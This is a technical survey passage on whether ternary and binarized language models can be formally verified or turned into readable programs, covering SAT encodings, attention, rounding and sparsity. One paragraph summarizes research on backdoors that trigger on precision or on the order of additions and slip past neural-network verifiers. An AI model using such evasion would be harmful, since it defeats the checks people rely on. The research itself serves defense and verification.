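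The second translation sorts the true statements to the front, as a cardinality network does, but a statement with a coefficient of 3 is entered three times. To require 2z₁ + 3z₂ + x₁ + … + x₆ ≥ 4, the formula sorts eleven values (two copies of z₁, three of z₂ and one of each x) and requires the fourth output to be true. Large coefficients would need too many copies, so encoders split them into digits and sort each digit's contributions separately.

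The third translation is a decision diagram that checks one statement at a time and keeps a running total of points. Paths that reach the same total can merge. When every statement is worth the same number of points, paths merge often, and the diagram grows only with the square of the number of statements. When the points differ, fewer paths merge, and in the worst case the diagram grows exponentially.

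A weighted constraint can sometimes be encoded in a small formula that still allows good deduction. *A Family of Encodings for Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT* (2011) describes a construction called the polynomial watchdog, whose size grows only as a fixed power of the constraint's size. Simple deduction reveals a violation as soon as the inputs fixed so far cause one, without further guessing. Later work reviewed in *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) reduced the size by a factor equal to the number of statements. But with thousands of inputs per neuron and hundreds of thousands of neurons, such a formula could still be enormous.

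The other option is a solver that handles the weighted constraint directly. It tracks the slack, which is the largest total the left side can still reach minus the threshold. In 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3, the coefficients add up to 6, so the slack starts at 3. If the solver sets x₁ to 0, the slack drops to 1. Setting x₂ to 0 as well would lower the total by 2, which is more than the slack, so x₂ must be 1. The solver can't yet fix x₃ or x₄, because the constraint can still hold with either one at 0.

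In a plain count, every undecided statement has the same weight, so the solver can fix all of them at once when the slack runs out. When the weights differ, it fixes the statements with the largest weights first and has to keep track of which those are. This takes extra work, but each neuron remains a single constraint. Group scales seem to hamper direct handling less than they hamper the other approaches here.

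### An exact formula for 16-bit scales

Decimal scales still allow the logical reading, because all of them are whole multiples of one small number. In the 16-bit format that Bonsai uses, every finite number is a whole multiple of 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive one. If the threshold is rounded up to the next multiple of 2⁻²⁴, the whole condition can be written in whole numbers.

The scale of 0.3 in the four-input neuron is an example. The nearest 16-bit number is 1229/4096, or about 0.30005. Multiplying everything by 4,096 gives

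$$4096x_1 + 4096x_2 + 1229x_3 + 1229x_4 \ge 4506,$$

which again passes and fails on the same inputs as before. This argument assumes exact addition. A real processor may also round intermediate results, and a formula for the deployed model would have to reproduce that rounding.

Whole-number scales also limit how many different totals a row can produce. The largest finite 16-bit value is 65,504, so a row of 4,096 inputs always has fewer than 2⁵² (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵) possible totals. There are 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ combinations of counts, so a great many must share a total. If all 32 scales lie between 1/64 and 1/32, each is a multiple of 2⁻¹⁶ and the row has at most about 8.4 million totals.

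By a rough calculation, splitting 4,096 bits into 32 groups, each with its own scale, about doubles the size of the formula. Counting all the bits together in binary takes about 4,100 full adders, the small circuits that add three bits. Counting the 32 groups separately takes about 3,900. Multiplying each count by its scale takes at most about 100 more per group, and adding the 32 results takes at most about 50 per addition, for a total under 9,000 adders. At about 14 clauses per adder, the formula grows from about 60,000 clauses to about 120,000.

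Group scales therefore need not make the formula huge if it uses binary addition, but that translation is the hardest for solvers to handle. Decision diagrams support much better deduction, but group scales can enlarge them more. A plain count of "at least 2,048 of 4,096" takes about 4.2 million nodes. With 32 scales between 1/64 and 1/32, a diagram that tracks the running total could need up to 17 billion nodes, although merging equivalent totals might reduce that considerably.

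Some of the methods for binarized networks still apply within each group, including Cheng and colleagues' shared counters. Two neurons with the same ternary weights in a group could share that group's count even if their scales differ, because the scale multiplies the count afterwards. Georganas and colleagues' program for running these models on laptop and desktop processors uses the same order, adding up whole numbers within each group and applying the scale once at the end.

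The formula is exact, but it is much harder to read. A person can understand "at least 38 of these 70 statements are true" and might work out what the statements have in common. In a row with 32 scales, the statements are split into 32 groups whose votes have different weights, and a reader can tell little about the outcome from any one group.

### Rotated weights in Bonsai 2

Bonsai 2 adds another step between the original activations and the ternary weights. PrismML stores its weights in what it calls a rotated basis. Before multiplying, the software must flip the signs of some values and apply a Hadamard transform, which replaces a block of activations with sums and differences of them. The usual purpose of such rotations is to spread out unusually large values, which reduces rounding error.

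For two inputs, leaving out a constant factor, the transform replaces x₁ and x₂ with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the stored weights are w₁ and w₂, the neuron computes

$$w_1(x_1+x_2)+w_2(x_1-x_2) = (w_1+w_2)\,x_1 + (w_1-w_2)\,x_2 .$$

If both stored weights are +1, the result is 2x₁, which doesn't depend on the second input even though neither stored weight is zero. If the stored weights are +1 and 0, the result is x₁ + x₂, which depends on both inputs. The weights on the original inputs can be any whole number from −2 to +2. If the transform mixes n inputs that share a scale, they can range from −n to n.

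The rotation is fixed and uses only addition and subtraction, so it doesn't rule out an exact formula. But it undermines the idea that a ternary matrix works like a wiring diagram, with a zero marking a missing connection. A verifier also can't work from the stored weights alone, because a formula that left out the rotation would describe a broken model. PrismML warns that older versions of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, can load one of the Bonsai 2 files but don't apply the rotation and produce gibberish.

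### Ways to restore a simple count

The most direct remedy is to use one scale per row, which fully restores the cardinality constraint. Many ternary models already do this or come close. Of the 29 models that Georganas and colleagues measured, only nine have a scale for every 128 weights: the four Bonsai models and five Qwen3 conversions from the CAT-Q family. BitNet has one scale per matrix. In the other 19, scales add only 0.003 to 0.027 bits per weight, equivalent to one 16-bit scale for about every 600 to 5,000 weights. That is about the length of a row in models of their size, so they probably have one scale per row.

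The loss of accuracy depends on how the model was made. BitNet was trained with a single scale per matrix and scored within about a point of a full-precision model of similar size. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a 132-million-parameter model on children's stories with one adjustable scale per layer. Its perplexity was 58.42, compared with 51.23 for the same design in full precision, and rose to 67.31 without the adjustable scales. The openPangu result suggests that switching a converted model to one scale per row without retraining could greatly reduce its accuracy. Retraining might recover much of the loss, but none of these studies compares the same large ternary model trained once with row scales and once with groups of 128.

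A less drastic remedy keeps the groups but allows only a few different scales. Groups with the same scale can then share one count, wherever they are in the row. If a row of 4,096 inputs uses two scales equally often, there are 2,049² (about 4.2 million) combinations of counts. With four scales, there are about 1.1 × 10¹². Two scales might still allow a readable rule like the one for the four-input neuron.

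Developers could also restrict scales to powers of two, such as 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Multiplying by one of these only shifts binary digits, so the formula needs no multiplication circuits. Many more combinations of inputs also give the same total, so a row that uses these four scales equally often has only 15,361 possible totals, less than four times as many as a plain count. In the four-input neuron, rounding 0.3 to ¼ changes none of the 16 answers. But rounding to the nearest power of two can make a scale up to about 41% too large or 29% too small. Across millions of groups, such errors could seriously reduce accuracy unless the model is trained for them. The studies above don't test powers of two or a small set of shared scales in ternary language models, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

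Jia and Rinard's image classifier lost no accuracy when all classes shared one scale in the last layer, which is a small piece of evidence that sharing scales can have little effect on accuracy. However, they trained the network with that restriction from the start, and it affected only one layer. A Bonsai model would need a single shared scale in every matrix. BitNet already has this, so the main obstacle to reading its neurons as counts is the precision of the activations.

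## The parts of a language model that low-bit weights leave unchanged

Ternary weights simplify only the steps in which a transformer multiplies activations by a stored matrix. In the other steps, activations combine with each other, and those steps are as hard for a solver to handle in BitNet as in a 16-bit model. The hardest is attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the prompt.

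### One token in a BitNet block

Each token enters a block of BitNet b1.58 2B4T as a list of 2,560 activations, according to Microsoft's published dimensions. The table shows the kinds of steps the block then applies. The first three repeat at every ternary matrix, and only the third uses ternary weights.

| Step | What the model does | What a solver has to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | divides all activations by a measure of their overall size | a square root, and division by a number that depends on the input |
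| Rounding to 8 bits | scales the largest activation to 127 and rounds the others to match | a maximum over the whole list, a division and rounding |
| Ternary matrix | adds and subtracts 8-bit numbers | addition with carrying |
| Attention scores | multiplies queries by keys | products of two unknowns |
| Softmax | turns scores into proportions | exponentials, and division by their sum |
| Mixing | multiplies the proportions by values | products of two unknowns |
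| Feed-forward function | replaces negative numbers with 0 and squares the rest | two cases and a square |
| Residual sum | adds the result to the activations that came in | addition at higher precision |

Wang and colleagues kept the other steps at higher precision because normalization and residual sums take little computing time, attention takes a smaller share of the work as models grow, and the last matrix has to produce precise probabilities. Even steps that take little computing time can be hard to verify.

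Normalization is one part of a language model that low-bit weights leave unchanged. In a binarized network, batch normalization uses constants fixed after training, so the neuron's threshold can absorb it. A transformer's normalization uses the current activations instead. A common version divides each one by the square root of their mean square. For the activations 3 and 4, the divisor is about 3.54, and the results are 0.85 and 1.13. If the first activation drops to 0, the divisor falls to 2.83 and the second result rises to 1.41, although its input is still 4. No fixed threshold can absorb this step because every output depends on every input.

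Rounding to 8 bits has the same effect. Suppose four normalized activations are 0.52, −1.20, 2.54 and 0.04. Scaling the largest to 127 means multiplying all four by 50, which gives the codes 26, −60, 127 and 2. If the third activation doubles to 5.08, the multiplier falls to 25 and the codes become 13, −30, 127 and 1. The other three codes halve even though their activations haven't changed. A verifier can read the weight scale β from the file as a constant, but the activation scale is another unknown in the formula.

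The ternary matrix comes next, and a typical row has about 1,500 non-zero weights. Summing one-bit inputs would take about 1,500 full adders per row. Summing 8-bit inputs takes roughly eight times as many, and the result can be any whole number from about −190,000 to 190,000. A binarized network would immediately reduce that result to one bit, so the next layer would receive only one-bit inputs. BitNet has no such step. Its feed-forward part uses a squared ReLU function, which Ma and colleagues chose partly because it produces many zeros, but whose output still depends on the size of each positive input. The residual sum then carries the result into the next block at higher precision.

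Converting a Qwen model into a Bonsai model likewise replaces the weights and leaves attention, softmax and normalization in place. If the software uses 16-bit floating-point activations, even the additions become harder to express in a formula. A floating-point number stores a few leading digits and an exponent, so the formula has to describe how the exponents are aligned before each addition and how the result is rounded afterwards.

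### Attention multiplies two computed numbers

For each token, attention uses ternary matrices to compute three lists: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the sum of the products of matching entries in one token's query and the other's key. Suppose one query entry is x₁ − x₂ and the matching key entry is x₃ + x₄, where the x's are activations. Their product is

$$(x_1-x_2)(x_3+x_4) = x_1x_3 + x_1x_4 - x_2x_3 - x_2x_4 .$$

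The ternary weights make every coefficient +1 or −1, but all four products of activations remain. If the activations were 0 or 1, x₁x₃ would be a single logical operation, "x₁ and x₃". Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 such operations and about 56 adders.

*D-Legion* (2026) describes a chip design for running BitNet models. The chip multiplies 8-bit activations by 2-bit weights in the ternary matrices, but by other 8-bit activations in attention.

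BitNet b1.58 2B4T has 30 blocks, each with 20 parallel copies of attention, called heads, and each query has 128 entries. A 100-token prompt contains 5,050 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one. Each head computes a score for every pair, which makes about 3 million scores and 388 million multiplications across the model. Mixing the value vectors takes another 388 million. A formula for the whole calculation would have to describe all of these multiplications, however few values the weights can take.

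Softmax comes between these two rounds of multiplication. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it computes e², e¹ and e⁰ and divides each by their sum, giving proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Changing the last score from 0 to 2 changes the proportions to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. A formula for the deployed model would also have to reproduce its software's approximation of the exponential.

### Rounding and the order of additions

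A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the model as it runs. In double precision, a 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors often split a long sum into parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs they process together.

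*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this. They took a digit classifier and added neurons that compute sums like the ones above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or switches to wrong answers, with 0.11% accuracy. One of these networks worked normally when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and failed when the same processor handled them one by one.

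The researchers then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. All ten configurations missed a backdoor triggered by a change in numerical precision. Six missed a backdoor that depends on the order of additions, which the researchers had triggered in practice. All ten also missed a harder order-dependent backdoor, though none of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size triggered it.

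These are deliberate attacks. In an honestly trained classifier, rounding should matter only when two answers have almost the same score. Language models have more opportunities for near-ties because they choose a new token at every step, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation can still be reliable if the software always adds in the same order and the verifier copies that order, the precision and the rounding rules exactly. They do not offer a verifier for software whose order of addition is unpredictable.

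Ternary weights do help within a single matrix multiplication, where they can make the result independent of the order of additions. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that 32-bit floating-point sums are exact in any order if all the terms are whole multiples of the same unit and their absolute values add up to at most 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) units. A ternary row with 2,560 8-bit inputs meets this condition, because the absolute values of its terms add up to at most 327,680 units.

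The guarantee does not cover 16-bit sums, because the most common 16-bit format cannot store every whole number above 2,048. Group scales can also break it. A scale near 0.02 is about 1,311 units of 2⁻¹⁶, so the sum over a row of 4,096 8-bit inputs with such scales can reach about 40 times the limit. The condition also does not cover softmax or normalization, whose results are not multiples of a convenient unit.

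Integer-only arithmetic would solve the problem for the whole model. With whole numbers, a fixed rounding rule and no overflow, additions give the same result in any order, and a formula can match the deployed model bit for bit. Jia and Rinard suggested quantized networks as a remedy in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores decimals as whole multiples of a fixed unit. Developers would need integer versions of the exponential, the square root and division. Ding, Liu and colleagues report in *BWTA* (2026) that some chip designers have already built approximations of this kind.

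Integer-only arithmetic would make a proof trustworthy but no easier to find, because the formula would still contain hundreds of millions of multiplications. It also doesn't require ternary weights, since a model with 8-bit weights could use it just as well.

### Networks that are only partly binarized

The SAT methods for binarized networks need every layer to be one-bit. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented the first method for networks that mix one-bit layers with ordinary ones. They extended Marabou, a verifier that treats each neuron's value as a real number, to handle the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and +1 for the rest.

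Marabou splits the problem into cases, one for each possible output of a sign neuron. As with ReLU neurons, fixing a case for every neuron leaves only linear equations and inequalities. Marabou first calculates bounds that rule out some combinations of cases, so it doesn't have to try them all.

One of the group's examples has a single input x between −1 and 1 and two sign neurons, which receive 3x + 1 and −4x + 2. The output is the sum of their two signs. Bounding each neuron separately gives a lower bound of −2 on the output. A linear approximation of both neurons together raises the bound to −8/9. Splitting into cases gives the exact minimum of 0, because the first neuron outputs −1 only when x is below −1/3 and the second only when x is above 1/2, so they never both output −1.

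Amir and colleagues tested the method on a small classifier for pictures of clothing that was 71% accurate. It had two one-bit convolutional blocks, with three and two filters, and an ordinary final layer. With eight processor cores and two hours per query, the solver settled 203 of 300 robustness queries. The 138 proofs of robustness took 9 seconds each on average, while the 65 counterexamples took about 22 minutes each.

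This approach could combine one-bit layers with ReLU neurons, but it wouldn't make attention linear. Even after the solver has fixed a case for every neuron, attention still multiplies queries by keys, and both are unknown.

### Bound propagation on transformers

Verifiers for transformers therefore replace each product with linear bounds. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between −1 and 1. Then two upper bounds always hold:

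$$qk \le q-k+1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le k-q+1 .$$

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second bound gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, these values are swapped. Using the lower of the two bounds at each point would be more precise, but the result would not be linear, and treating the two bounds as separate cases for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

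Earlier verifiers always used the same one of these two bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead takes a weighted average of them and adjusts the weighting for each product until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The paper tests the method on models with up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each query, one word's activations could vary within a given distance. With six layers, the new method could prove robustness at up to 3.6 times the distance the previous method could, but with one layer the gain was small. The six-layer models use a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the activations' spread, and that division is one of the steps that make BitNet hard to describe.

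Two 2026 papers identify different parts of attention as the main obstacle to verification. *Vertex-Softmax* focuses on softmax and gives a fast way to calculate its exact worst case when each score can vary independently within a known range. Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves that the hard part is multiplying queries by keys. The exact worst case for a head is efficient to compute if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can vary too. The two results are compatible because *Vertex-Softmax* takes the score ranges as given, and the query-key products make good ranges hard to find. Ataei's result weakens the case for ternary weights more, since ternary weights leave those products in place.

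Ataei also tested a new bounding method on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The method's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard bound propagation. But each calculation covers only one head, and a verifier for the whole model would have to carry the bounds through 12 blocks.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to verify the whole of GPT-2 small. They took 50 inputs of eight tokens each and checked whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when all the input activations change slightly. The method certified 45 of the 50 inputs when it compared that token with only the 19 next most likely tokens, and 20 when it used the full vocabulary. Each input took about 18 seconds.

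These results are weaker than formal proofs. To carry bounds through many layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error from samples and doubled it as a safety margin. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate could be too low. A guaranteed bound exists, but it is much looser, and they did not use it for their reported results on the whole model. The permitted changes are also tiny, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, so the result doesn't show what happens if someone changes a word.

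The method becomes harder to use as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the group checked only whether heads in the second layer keep attending most to the same token. They certified 41% of cases, though judging by an attack search, up to 91% might be stable. Each input took about 45 minutes. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has nearly six times as many parameters. None of these methods requires low-bit weights, and GPT-2 doesn't have them.

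### Transformers with one-bit activations

The direct way to recover the simple logic of binarized networks is to make a transformer's activations one-bit as well. If query and key entries are −1 or +1, each product only records whether they agree, and a score is again a count of agreements. Ternary entries work too. If q⁺ means "q is +1" and q⁻ means "q is −1", and likewise for k, then

$$qk = q^+k^+ + q^-k^- - q^+k^- - q^-k^+ ,$$

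so a score over 128 entries becomes a count over 512 "and" statements.

Researchers have come fairly close to this with BERT, a Google model that classifies text but doesn't write it. *BiBERT* (2022) reports that binarizing attention costs much more accuracy than binarizing the feed-forward part. Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2022), in *BiT*, narrowed the loss by training a series of models, each learning from one with slightly higher precision. Ding and colleagues kept the binary weights but made most activations ternary, because many activations are close to zero and a one-bit value of −1 or +1 can't represent that. They compare the models' average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

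| BERT version | Weights | Activations | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32-bit | 32-bit | 83.9 |
| BWTA (2026) | binary | mostly ternary | 80.4 |
| BiT (2022) | binary | one-bit | 77.5 |
| BiBERT (2022) | binary | one-bit | 67.0 |

Models that write text lose more performance. Ding and colleagues converted 30% of the layers in BitNet models, which already had ternary weights, to their format. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 11.20 to 15.58, and average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 47.2% to 44.8%. They call the performance comparable, but a 39% rise in perplexity is large when 70% of the layers are unchanged.

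Larger models lose performance even with several bits per activation if developers convert them without full retraining. *BWLA* (2026) describes a method for giving existing models binary weights. With 16-bit activations, a converted Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters kept about 75% of its original performance on three reasoning tests. With 6-bit activations, earlier conversion methods gave scores of roughly chance level on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and zero on mathematics and programming. BWLA did much better than those methods at 6 bits, but 6-bit activations are still far from one-bit activations.

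Spiking language models use another kind of one-bit activation. Their neurons add up input over several time steps and send a 1, called a spike, when the total reaches a threshold. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) presents one that also does without softmax. Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, scaled spiking models to 1.5 billion parameters. Their models matched ordinary ones on language understanding and common-sense tests but were clearly worse at predicting text.

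A spike can carry more than one bit, because its timing also carries information. One spike in one of 16 time slots can represent any 4-bit number. *Matterhorn* (2026) uses spike timing to exactly reproduce LLaMA models with 4-bit activations, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A verifier would have to track every time step, so it would still have to handle the equivalent of 4-bit arithmetic. Other designs use spikes for only some of their matrix inputs. In the 874-million-parameter model in *Spike-Aware INT8 Execution for Spiking Language Models on Commodity CPUs* (2026), two large matrices in each block receive one-bit inputs, while the matrices that compute queries, keys and values receive ordinary numbers.

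Nobody appears to have formally verified a transformer with one-bit activations. Ding and colleagues measured BWTA's accuracy and speed, and Yang and colleagues still described certified binarized language models as future work in 2025. BWTA would not translate directly into counts either. Its matrix multiplications take binary and ternary inputs, but the program converts their results back to floating-point numbers, and softmax runs before the model rounds the attention proportions to 0 or 1. To fit the existing SAT methods, a model would also need one-bit or simple integer replacements for softmax, normalization and the residual sum, and each replacement could reduce accuracy further.

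## Whether a readable program can be extracted from a low-bit model

The proposed alternative to proving a model safe with a solver is to extract a readable program from it. There is little evidence that binary or ternary weights make this easier. Researchers have obtained readable parts of transformers by removing almost all the connections or by rebuilding the part they wanted to check, and both methods work with ordinary decimal weights.

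### Exact, short and readable formulas

The small network checked by hand earlier outputs 1 exactly when x₃ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. This formula is exact, short and readable, so anyone who reads it can predict every output. A formula can also be exact but long, or short but hard to read.

Exactness alone is easy to get, because every network that runs on real hardware has an exact formula, whatever its weights.

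A formula's length depends partly on the form it is written in. A circuit that multiplies two numbers is fairly small, but a decision diagram (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) for the middle digit of the product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. Short programs can also be unreadable. The code of a cryptographic hash function fits on a page or two, yet nobody can tell from reading it which input produces a given output.

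A binarized network's list of counting rules is exact, but it is about as long and as hard to read as the list of weights. A more useful form would show directly how the output depends on the input.

### Decision diagrams of small networks

A computer can quickly answer questions about a whole decision diagram, such as how many inputs lead to each result.

For a single neuron, coarse weights keep the diagram small because many paths reach the same running total and merge. With 256 inputs and ternary weights, the diagram has at most about 16,000 nodes. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained single neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel black-and-white images, then reduced the precision of the weights. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one decimal digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number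 of digits, and at five digits the computer ran out of memory in all ten trials.

This advantage fades when several neurons read the same inputs, because the flowchart has to track all their counts at once. Suppose ten neurons with binary weights read 64 pixels. After 32 pixels, each count can have 33 values, so the ten counts have up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations. In principle, that is enough to give each of the 4.3 billion possible half-read images its own path.

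Zhang and colleagues, who built the BDD4BNN tool, tried to compile five binarized digit classifiers into diagrams that covered every possible image:

| Pixels | Hidden neurons | Binary weights | Accuracy | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 380 | 12% | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 832 | 29% | 18,864 |
| 16 | 96 | 3,392 | 25% | 17,636 |
| 36 | 25 | 790 | 27% | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 740 | 49% | unfinished after 8 hours |

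The number of pixels affected the diagram's size far more than the number of weights did. The 36-pixel network, whose weights fit into 99 bytes, recognizes barely a quarter of the digits. Its exact diagram still has 153 million nodes and took three hours to build.

Zhang and colleagues handled larger networks by considering only images close to a given one. For a network with 784 pixels and 180 hidden neurons, the diagram for all images within four pixel changes, about 16 billion of them, had about 86,000 nodes on average and took seven seconds. Such a diagram is too large for a person to read, but it gives an exact count of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues used these exact counts to check the 2019 tool, which only estimates the number of wrong answers. Its estimates were within the promised range on 89 of 115 queries (77%), slightly under the promised 80%.

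Some networks have much smaller diagrams. Shi and colleagues compiled a classifier for 256-pixel images, with one-bit activations and decimal weights, that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 with 98.74% accuracy. Its exact diagram had only 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. This can't be compared fairly with Zhang and colleagues' networks, because Shi and colleagues used a more compact type of diagram and their task had two classes instead of ten. But their result shows that a network with decimal weights can have a fairly short exact description if its activations are one-bit. The diagram was probably smaller because each neuron in the first layer read only a patch of nine pixels.

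A diagram with 28,735 edges is still too large to read, so Shi and colleagues had a computer search it. One search looked for the smallest set of pixels that determines the network's output for a given image. For one picture of a zero, three white pixels were enough to make the network output "zero" regardless of the other 253 pixels. The group then set those other pixels to make the image look like a one, and the network still output "zero". The three-pixel rule is exact and easy to read, but it explains only one output. It also shows that the network does not recognize a zero by its shape, as a person would.

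### The case for sparse ternary recurrent networks

Some supporters of extraction propose training a recurrent network instead of a transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, rather than looking back at every earlier token. With ternary weights and one-bit activations, each update becomes a logic circuit. Chip-design tools could then simplify this circuit by deleting connections with weight zero and gates that have no effect. Supporters suspect that the remaining circuit would separate into mostly independent modules, which people could study one at a time using SAT solvers.

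This plan would avoid attention and many-valued activations, two of the main obstacles to verifying BitNet. Critics object that a network with coarser numbers needs many more neurons, and they doubt that the larger network would be any easier to read. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. Coarser numbers make overlapping patterns interfere more, so a network needs more neurons to store the same concepts. A ternary network as capable as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, might need more than 140 billion.

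Supporters reply that the number of weights matters less than the number of gates left after simplification, which could be small even if the network starts out larger. Some would welcome a far larger network, because a neuron that handles a single concept is easier to label than one that handles many.

The models of 2026 weaken part of the critics' objection. BitNet and the newer Bonsai models have average scores close to those of full-precision models of similar size, so ternary weights alone don't seem to require many more neurons. But the recurrent plan also needs one-bit activations, which have reduced transformers' accuracy much more than ternary weights have.

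The supporters' hope for simplification rests mostly on an intuition that a network has to discard information to generalize. Even with one-bit activations, each of BitNet's 1.2 billion non-zero weights would need about one full adder, or five gates, for a total of about 6 billion gates. The tools would have to remove all but one gate in 6,000 to reduce that to a million.

A recurrent network whose memory units each store one bit is also a finite-state machine. With only 300 such units, it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, which is too many to list, so the machine is readable only if its update rules are readable.

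### A test with modular addition

Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, tested whether binary or ternary weights lead a transformer to learn a simpler algorithm. The task was addition modulo 113. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Li hoped that a network with discrete weights might learn a similarly discrete method.

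Ordinary transformers learn something else. Earlier research had found that a one-layer transformer treats the numbers as angles. It represents a and b by sines and cosines, combines these into the angle for a + b, and gives each possible answer c a score. Leaving out constant factors, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

where k runs over a few frequencies that the network picks up in training. For 100 + 50, the answer c = 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, so 37 gets the highest possible score.

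Li trained one-layer transformers with binary and ternary weights and compared them with a full-precision one. Each model had four attention heads, 128 activations per token and 512 feed-forward neurons. The networks first memorized the training examples and only later began to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. Grokking happened only when training penalized large weights, as in full-precision networks. The binary networks needed far fewer passes through the data to grok.

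The binary and ternary networks showed the same signs of an angle-based method as the full-precision one. Waves with a few strong frequencies appeared in the embedding matrix, which turns input numbers into activations, and in the final scores. The binary network was harder to analyze because it had more noise around these waves and formulas with a single frequency described its neurons less well. The ternary network fell between the other two in this respect. Li concluded that the results are evidence against using low-bit weights to make language models more readable.

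That evidence is limited to one toy task and one basic training method. Li did not establish exactly which algorithm the networks had learned, and other researchers have found at least two angle-based algorithms for this task. Only the weights were binary or ternary, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks with one-bit activations.

Li also kept the embedding and output matrices at full precision, because training failed when they were binary. The waves appear in the embedding matrix, and a matrix of −1s and +1s could store them only crudely, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would learn if it had nowhere to store smooth waves.

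Li also argues more generally that a binary network can't have access to a better algorithm, because a full-precision network can copy any binary network by using the same weights. But training may not find every algorithm that a network can represent, so restricting the weights could still help if it ruled out messy solutions and left simpler ones. In Li's experiment it did not have that effect.

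### How many connections ternary models leave out

A ternary model with enough zeros might be readable because so many connections are missing. Georganas and colleagues found that between 29.7% and 51.5% of the weights were zero in 29 ternary language models. The table shows how many inputs a neuron with 2,560 possible inputs would keep at some of these shares. For comparison, the last row gives a transformer that researchers trained to be readable.

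| Model | Weights equal to zero | Connections left out of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 29.7% | 1,801 |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 42.2% | 1,480 |
| CAT-Q Qwen3-1.7B, the highest share | 51.5% | 1,242 |
| Sparsest readable transformer | about 99.9% | about 3 |

Much of this sparsity is probably a by-product of rounding. If the original weights follow a bell curve, BitNet's rounding rule alone turns roughly the smallest 31% of them into zeros. So a zero often replaces a weight that was small but may still have mattered. The zeros are also scattered through the matrices, so they don't divide a model into separate parts.

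Larger models are not consistently sparser either. In the ParetoQ family, the share of zeros rises from 41% to 47% as the models grow, while in the TriLM family it falls from 41% to 39%.

The readable transformer in the last row comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The remaining weights were ordinary decimals. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task while everything else was held at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

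One of these circuits determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

A circuit for nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers understood this circuit well enough to correctly predict that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong ending.

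Gao and colleagues write that models made this way are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the best models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas BitNet has 1.2 billion. Each circuit they studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though the circuits were small.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

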